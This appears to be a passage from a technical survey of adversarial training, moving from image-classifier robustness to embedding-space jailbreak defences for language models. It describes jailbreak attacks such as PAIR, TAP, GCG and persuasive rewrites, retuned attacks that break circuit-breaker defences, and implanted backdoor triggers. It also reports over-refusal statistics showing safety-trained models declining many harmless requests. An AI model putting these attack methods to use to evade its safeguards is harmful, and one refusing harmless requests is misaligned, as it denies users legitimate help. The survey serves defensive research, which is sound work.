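| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
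| Extra training data, 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| MixedNUTS, 2024 | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The most robust model was trained on 300 million images from generative models. Its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the standard model in the table. MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with a standard one, which raises clean accuracy but sacrifices some robustness.

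The standard model in the table is a weak baseline, though. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with several kinds of standard model and found that the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 99.5%, which is 5.8 points above the most robust model. The gap is larger on harder data, even between models with the same architecture, averaging 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255. The ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe, so a comparison with newer versions of the same networks would probably widen the ImageNet gap.

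The best CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy. Progress on these leaderboards has slowed, and Bunzel notes that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024.

Scale alone probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predict from them that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, about the accuracy of the people in their study. They estimate that getting there would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data, whereas their best model used a little over 10²¹.

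### FreeLB

FreeLB perturbs word embeddings while a language model learns a task such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its inner search is ordinary PGD with a Frobenius ball, but it uses the gradients differently. Standard PGD training uses only the weight gradient at the final perturbation, whereas FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all K passes:

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

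Here X is the sequence of word embeddings. The developer updates the weights once, using g, so each example counts as K slightly different examples. With three steps, the model trains on the random starting point and the points reached after the first and second ascent steps. The third step moves the perturbation again, but the model never trains on the result.

Many language models train with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. If those parts change between ascent steps, each step attacks a slightly different network. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, *FreeLB* raised RoBERTa-large's median score from 67.6 to 69.3 when the parts changed between steps, and to 71.1 when they stayed the same.

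FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Most tasks improved, but one got worse:

| Task | BERT-base | With FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| RTE, whether one sentence follows from another | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| CoLA, grammatical judgements | 52.1 | 54.5 |
| QNLI, whether a passage answers a question | 90.5 | 91.8 |
| MNLI, inference across many kinds of text | 84.6 | 85.7 |
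| SST-2, positive or negative reviews | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same (accuracy) | 84.8 | 83.5 |

The gain was smaller for RoBERTa, a stronger model, whose GLUE score rose from 88.5 to 88.8 with FreeLB. The FreeLB result came from an ensemble of seven models for each task.

### VILLA

VILLA, developed by Gan and colleagues, extends this approach to images. Their main model, UNITER, takes word embeddings and features of image regions from a separate object detector. VILLA perturbs the region features first and then the word embeddings, never both at once. The detector stays fixed, so training never includes altered pixels.

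The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{at}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{kl}}$$

The first is the usual loss on clean inputs, and the second is the loss on perturbed inputs with the same correct answers. The third penalises any difference between the model's clean prediction p and its perturbed prediction p_δ. For the image, it is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\delta\,\|\,p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\delta)\Big]$$

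with a matching term for the text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the model gives a bus a 70% chance of being red, 25% of being orange and 5% of being blue. The loss on the correct answer considers only the 70%, but the KL term also penalises a perturbation that swaps the probabilities of orange and blue. It has much the same purpose as the second term in TRADES.

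With adversarial training, UNITER-large's accuracy on visual question answering (VQA) rose from 74.02% to 74.87%. On visual commonsense reasoning (VCR), where the model must choose both an answer and a reason for it, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 65.7%. Gan and colleagues also tested the method on the smaller UNITER-base. Its average score over six tasks rose from 78.06 to 78.57 with adversarial pre-training, to 78.88 with adversarial fine-tuning and to 79.21 with both.

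Perturbing only the image features raised UNITER-base's clean VQA accuracy from 72.70% to 73.50%, whereas perturbing pixels usually lowers clean accuracy. Perturbing only the text gave the same gain. Perturbing both gave 73.59%, just 0.09 percentage points more than perturbing either one.

The KL term accounted for a larger share of the gain on VQA than on VCR. In a comparison limited to fine-tuning, FreeLB's method raised UNITER-base's VQA accuracy by 0.12 points, while VILLA raised it by 0.59. On VCR, the gains were 1.42 points with FreeLB and 1.99 with VILLA.

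Part of these gains could come from extra computation. Gan and colleagues gave UNITER and VILLA the same number of pre-training steps, but each adversarial step takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their results for a second model, LXMERT, suggest that extra computation doesn't explain all of the gains. LXMERT trained with VILLA was less accurate on the training questions and more accurate on new ones, as one would expect if the perturbations reduced overfitting.

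### Does random noise work as well?

If the benefit comes from reducing overfitting, the perturbations may not need to be adversarial. NEFTune (2023) adds random noise to word embeddings while a language model learns to follow instructions, and this improved judges' ratings of the models' answers. But ratings of conversational answers are quite different from accuracy on GLUE or VQA, so NEFTune doesn't show that noise could replace the attack in FreeLB or VILLA.

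Neither of those studies includes a version trained on random noise alone. FreeLB relies partly on noise, because with three steps a third of its weight gradient comes from the random starting point. A fair test would replace each ascent step with a random step of the same length and keep everything else the same, including the number of passes. If the scores did not drop, a developer who only wanted better performance on clean inputs could skip the attack and save most of the computation.

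Training with random noise is no substitute for adversarial training as a defence, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with Gaussian noise, and it kept 94.6% clean accuracy but had 0.15% accuracy under a 20-step attack.

### Why the results differ

The main difference is probably how much the perturbation disturbs an ordinary model. At 8/255, AutoAttack lowers a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to zero, so a robust classifier has to rely on different features. FreeLB's perturbations are much milder. Even with ordinary fine-tuning, the 2,000-step attacks described earlier raised the loss by a median of only about 0.01 or less. Those tests understate the worst cases, because they used examples that every model classified correctly and a smaller radius where the FreeLB model would otherwise have failed,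 but the typical example still needed little protection. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, such mild perturbations correspond to a radius well below η, where the weak features remain useful.

Clean accuracy also falls as the radius grows when the rest of the method stays the same. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a one-step attack that uses an lp norm instead of the l-infinity norm to avoid catastrophic overfitting, and tested them with AutoAttack:

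| Radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.0% | 76.1% |
| 4/255 | 85.7% | 62.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 42.4% |

The amount of data also explains some of the difference. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. With few examples, the perturbations work like extra data. FreeLB's largest gains came on small datasets such as RTE and CoLA, which fits this explanation. But scores also rose by about a point on MNLI, which has 393,000 examples, and fell on MRPC, which has only 3,700. Starting from a pre-trained model may matter as much as the size of the dataset.

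The loss function does not fully explain whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. VILLA and TRADES both combine a clean loss with a KL term, but TRADES still loses clean accuracy at an epsilon of 8/255. FreeLB improved results on most GLUE tasks without a separate loss on clean inputs.

FreeLB and VILLA train the model to give the same correct answer with and without the perturbation, whereas jailbreak defences such as CAT, ADPO and SafeMLLM train it to refuse requests that it would otherwise answer, which can also change its behaviour on other requests. FreeLB and VILLA therefore show that training on perturbed embeddings doesn't have to lower clean accuracy, but they don't show that a jailbreak defence built on the same search will avoid lowering it. Neither tested whether its models resisted jailbreaks.

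### Lost ability or over-refusal?

A lower benchmark score can mean that a model has become worse at the task or that it refuses more often. A developer can separate the two by running the original and the trained model on the same N questions and marking which ones the trained model refuses. If C is the number of correct answers in a group of questions, the fall in the score is exactly

$$\underbrace{\frac{C_{\text{orig}}(\text{refused})}{N}}_{\text{over-refusal}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{C_{\text{orig}}(\text{answered})-C_{\text{new}}(\text{answered})}{N}}_{\text{lost ability}}$$

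"Refused" and "answered" describe what the trained model did, and a refusal counts as wrong.

Suppose the original model answers 120 of 200 harmless questions correctly and the trained model answers 96. The trained model refuses 30 questions, 18 of which the original got right. On the other 170, the original got 102 right and the trained model got 96. Accuracy has fallen by 12 percentage points, 9 from over-refusal and 3 from lost ability.

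The published jailbreak studies don't report this breakdown, but some of their results hint at it. ADPO lowered MM-Vet scores much less when its refusals included explanations, so most of the original drop probably didn't come from a loss of visual ability. CAT's version of Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions, so over-refusal can account for at most 3.8 percentage points of any drop in its MMLU score.

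### What each remedy can fix

Utility data mainly prevents over-refusal, and without it SafeMLLM made two of three models nearly unusable. But the examples have to resemble the requests the model might wrongly refuse. After CAT, Phi-3 refused about a third of the harmless test requests, even though seven of every eight training examples were ordinary ones. When this happens, adding harmless requests phrased like harmful ones, such as "Tell me how to kill a process on my computer", is a better fix than adding more general conversation.

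Utility data can also help a model keep its skills, but only those the examples exercise. Five hundred ordinary image questions may do little to preserve the ability to read small print if few of them involve text.

Two kinds of KL term serve different purposes. The kind in TRADES and VILLA penalizes differences between a model's predictions with and without the perturbation, which makes the model more stable. It can't prevent over-refusal by itself, because a model that refuses everything gives the same answer in both cases and receives no penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the classifier that always answers +1 also receives no penalty.

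The other kind compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original on ordinary requests u:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot\mid u)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid u)\big)$$

This term penalises both new refusals and changes in the model's ordinary answers. It needs no written reference answers, since the original model supplies the target probabilities. However, it also preserves the original model's mistakes, including any refusals of harmless requests. A developer should keep harmful requests out of this term, or it will train the model to keep the behaviour that the defence is meant to remove.

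A smaller radius helps when the perturbation removes information that the model needs. For instance, LLaVA kept more of its captioning ability when FARE trained the encoder at 2/255 instead of 4/255, although it was less robust to the larger attack. Shrinking the radius may not reduce over-refusal much, because safety training can make a model over-defensive without any perturbation, as happened with InternVL2-8B.

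Before changing the radius, it is therefore worth training one version with ε = 0 and the same data, losses and number of updates. If this version refuses as many harmless requests as the adversarially trained one, the developer should change the training examples or the weights of the losses. If it keeps abilities that the adversarially trained version lost, changing the radius is a better first step.

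## Does the robustness hold against attacks outside the ball?

Adversarial training often helps against attacks outside the ball, but the benefit varies greatly between attacks and is not guaranteed. The robustness is empirical, meaning only that the attacks run on the model failed. Even inside the ball, PGD checks only the points along its path and may miss a more damaging one. A model may also be less robust around new inputs than around those it trained on. Certified methods prove that no perturbation within a stated radius can change a classifier's answer on a given input. Randomised smoothing, for example, takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input and uses the winner's margin to calculate a radius within which, with high probability, the result would stay the same.

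### Larger radii and other norms

The simplest way to attack outside the ball is to use a larger radius. An embedding-space attack with no limit on perturbation size broke every model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained.

Robustness can also fail when an attack is limited by a different norm. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against l-infinity attacks of radius 4/255. The classifier kept 71.0% accuracy under those attacks but only 16.4% under l1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes and so let an attacker alter a few pixels heavily. The l1 limit was about a sixth of the total change that the l-infinity ball allows when every colour value changes by the maximum.

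The model of Tsipras and colleagues shows how this conflict can arise. An l-infinity attack of radius 2η reverses its many weak features, while an l1 attack of radius 2 can reverse its one strong feature instead. A +1 example under the l-infinity attack therefore has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1, and so does a −1 example under the l1 attack. No classifier can tell the two apart, so

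$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty + \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 \;\le\; 1$$

The loss in robustness from defending against two norms at once is less extreme on real images. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier on the more damaging of the two attacks for each image, it kept 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could choose either norm. A model trained and tested only on l1 attacks kept 66.2%.

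No published study appears to have trained a language model on embeddings in one norm and attacked it in another. The results could differ a lot, because an l2 ball lets an attack concentrate its changes on a few coordinates. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, doubt that any such ball covers all the representations that could lead to harmful behaviour. Their defence does not use a ball, and instead trains the model to represent a harmful instruction the way it represents a nearby one that gets a safe answer.

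### Attacks that work through meaning

A paraphrase of a harmful written request, or a picture of its text, can keep the same meaning while lying far outside any small ball around the original. Jain and colleagues list typographic attacks, which put words into images, as one way to exploit a multimodal model's tendency to follow instructions. Distance is a poor guide to meaning because two pictures of the same sentence in different fonts can differ at thousands of pixels, while adding the word "not" changes only a few. A ball large enough to cover every version of a harmful request would also contain harmless requests.

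Embedding-space defences have been tested against an attack of this kind, FigStep, which uses pictures of text. CAT only about halved FigStep's success rate, while SafeMLLM cut it to zero. SafeMLLM doesn't use an epsilon-ball, so its result doesn't show that a ball of some radius would cover such attacks.

### Misleading gradients

A defence can look strong because PGD follows bad gradients and fails to find damaging inputs that exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defences and found that seven relied on this effect. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on it, and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 0.031.

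Gradients can be misleading when a defence randomises its input, runs a very deep computation or includes a step with no useful derivative. Q-MLLM, for instance, replaces visual features with entries from a fixed set, and the derivative of that step is zero or undefined. A fair test would replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

Adversarial training can also make a model look more robust to gradient-based attacks than it is. Tramèr and Boneh attacked a handwritten-digit classifier trained against l-infinity perturbations of 0.3. It kept 78.1% accuracy under a gradient-based l2 attack but 14.0% under a gradient-free one. The network's first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most pixels in these images are black, so the gradient barely reflected the effect of larger changes.

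A poorly tuned attack can inflate a result in the same way. Circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal representations behind harmful answers, originally limited an unbounded embedding attack to a success rate of 15.7% on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7% by changing the attack's optimiser and starting point. When they also judged 20 answers per request, the success rate rose to 100% on both models.

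Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of misleading gradients:

- One-step attacks beat multi-step ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Unbounded attacks don't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger radius doesn't raise the success rate.

CAT passes the third check because unbounded attacks broke its models. SafeMLLM's near-zero attack success rates would be more convincing if it passed the same check. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that passing all five checks doesn't rule out gradient obfuscation, because the list doesn't capture every case.

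### Robustness that decays with training

Longer training can make a model less robust to attacks on new inputs. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against PGD at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. The error on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This robust overfitting is separate from the sudden collapse that one-step training can cause, and it affects multi-step methods too.

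The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that does best against attacks on held-out data. With early stopping, ordinary PGD training matched the 43.4% error reported for TRADES, so this change could account for TRADES's apparent advantage. Regularisation and data augmentation did no better than early stopping, except that extra unlabelled images sometimes produced a better checkpoint.

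There is very little evidence on robust overfitting in embedding space. In *Improving robustness of language models from a geometry-aware perspective*, a 2022 study of text classifiers, accuracy under attack rose slowly during embedding-space training, with no sign of decay. Jailbreak defences train on far fewer examples, which could make overfitting more likely. SafeMLLM, for example, uses each of its 100 harmful requests about ten times. Measuring attack success on new requests every few dozen iterations would show whether SafeMLLM trains for too long.

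### Held-out attacks and implanted triggers

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested whether robustness carries over to failures the developer didn't train against. They first fine-tuned each model on poisoned data to implant triggers, which are inputs that produce a response chosen in advance. They then fine-tuned it on clean data with ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random noise in a hidden layer. For text, ordinary adversarial training perturbed token embeddings, so it directly tests embedding-space training.

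Each method's trade-off between clean performance and robustness depends on the radius and when training stops, so Casper and colleagues plotted the best trade-offs for each method and compared the areas under the curves.

The image experiment used a ResNet-50 classifier with eight triggers (four patches and four natural features of a scene) and 18 classes of attack that excluded FGSM and PGD. Latent training improved the area by 68% more than pixel training did for both the held-out attacks and the patch triggers, and by 1.5% more for the natural triggers. In most checkpoints, the classifier was less robust to the held-out attacks than before pixel training.

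The differences were much smaller for text. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent training's advantage over embedding-space training was 1.1% for adversarial examples written by people and 1.0% for triggers. On Llama-2-7B-chat, latent training removed triggers better with Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, but embedding-space training did better with the BeaverTails dataset. All three methods strengthened the triggers under some settings instead of removing them.

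The researchers tried perturbing several hidden layers and chose one based on clean and robust performance. Ordinary training involved no such choice, so part of latent training's advantage may come from tuning. The researchers did not test jailbreaks.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* by Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compares embedding-space training with latent training. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat with each method using the same code, then removed the direction in its hidden activations most closely associated with refusal. This attack needs access to the weights and alters every layer, so it is very different from a small change to the input. The model still refused 38.1% of 520 harmful requests after embedding-space training, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 16.9% after latent training. Embedding-space training therefore gave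 some protection against an attack not used in training, though the model still failed to refuse most requests.

### What discrete attacks add

An earlier comparison of methods for language models suggested that perturbing embeddings was not enough for security. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found that perturbing the input text improved robustness more, while perturbing the embeddings improved performance on ordinary inputs more.

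*MixAT* combines the two by searching an l2 ball around persuasive rewrites of each harmful request. The table shows its results on Zephyr-7B for 40 requests. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly. In the "at least one" column, a request counts as broken if any of seven tests succeeded, including simply asking. The last column shows how many harmless requests the model answered out of the 250 in XSTest, a test for over-refusal.

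| Training | Persuasive rewrites | TAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| CAT | 25.0% | 27.5% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Rewrites only | 2.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

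Robustness carried over best between attacks of a similar kind. CAT resists optimised suffixes fairly well but often fails against PAIR. Training on rewrites stops most rewriting attacks, but GCG still succeeds 55.0% of the time. R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, stopped GCG completely in the same tests but complied with 65.0% of persuasive rewrites.

MixAT also resisted PAIR and TAP, although its training included neither attack. This may be because the rewrites it trains on use a variety of persuasion strategies, 40 in all. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the "at least one" rate was 82.5% after CAT and 7.5% after MixAT.

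The training attacks have to adapt as the model changes. When the researchers generated all the attacks in advance on the original Llama-3-8B, the "at least one" rate was 52.5%, compared with 25% for standard MixAT. Adding GCG suffixes to the training mix reduced the rate to 15%, but training Zephyr this way took 16 hours on one H200 processor instead of about two.

Over-refusal remains a serious problem. Llama-3-8B answered 98.0% of the XSTest requests before training, 48.4% after CAT and 40.0% after MixAT. The MixAT version answered 85.0% of the 40 simpler harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote, so an easy test can miss most of the over-refusal. These models are all text-only, but a version for images could search around pictures of text, which ADPO already includes in its training data.

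### Giving hard examples more weight

In May 2026, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues introduced WARDEN in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. It keeps the embedding attack and its ball but changes how the losses on different examples combine. CAT averages them equally, so a few requests that still break the model may have little influence on the update. WARDEN gives example i, with adversarial loss Lᵢ, the weight

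$$w_i=\frac{\exp(L_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(L_j/\tau)}$$

A smaller τ puts more weight on the hardest examples. If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3, the hardest gets 38% of the weight at τ = 10 and 79% at τ = 1. WARDEN adjusts τ during training, subject to a limit on how far the weights may move from equal, measured by KL divergence. The paper also calls this limit ε, but it is unrelated to the size of a perturbation.

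WARDEN helped most where the original method had left attack success rates high. On Mistral-7B, it cut the average rate after CAPO training from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of simple harmless requests. On Zephyr-7B, it cut the rate after CAPO training from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. It also reduced the already low rates after MixAT training, from 1.25% to zero on Zephyr and from 3.1% to 1.25% on Llama-3-8B.

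These averages cover direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. They leave out PAIR, TAP and persuasive rewrites, which were the most effective attacks against CAT in the *MixAT* tests, so they don't show whether WARDEN fixes CAT's weakness to them. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting known attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to very different ones.

### What a sound test includes

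A test of an embedding-space defence should give the attacker every advantage that a real one might have:

- At least one attack should exploit knowledge of how the defence works, for instance by aiming for a different kind of compliant answer from the one used in training.
- The radius should range from below the training value to no limit, in more than one norm. Easley and Farquhar offer another scale, the share of each embedding's coordinates that the attacker controls, which they vary from 1/32 to all of them.
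- The attack should take many more steps than it did in training and restart from several points. Tramèr and Boneh used 100 steps and 20 restarts on CIFAR-10, although their training attacks took 10 or 20 steps.
- Some attacks should use no gradients, and some should change the wording or put the request into an image.
- Harmless prompts should resemble the harmful ones in wording and format, including harmless text in pictures.

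The score should count the requests on which at least one attack succeeds, because averages can hide weaknesses. After CAT, the most successful single attack on Zephyr worked on 55.0% of requests, but at least one attack worked on 67.5%. The number of answers sampled also matters. When *MixAT* sampled ten answers per prompt from its Llama-3 model, raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, barely changed the average success rate but increased the chance that at least one answer was harmful.
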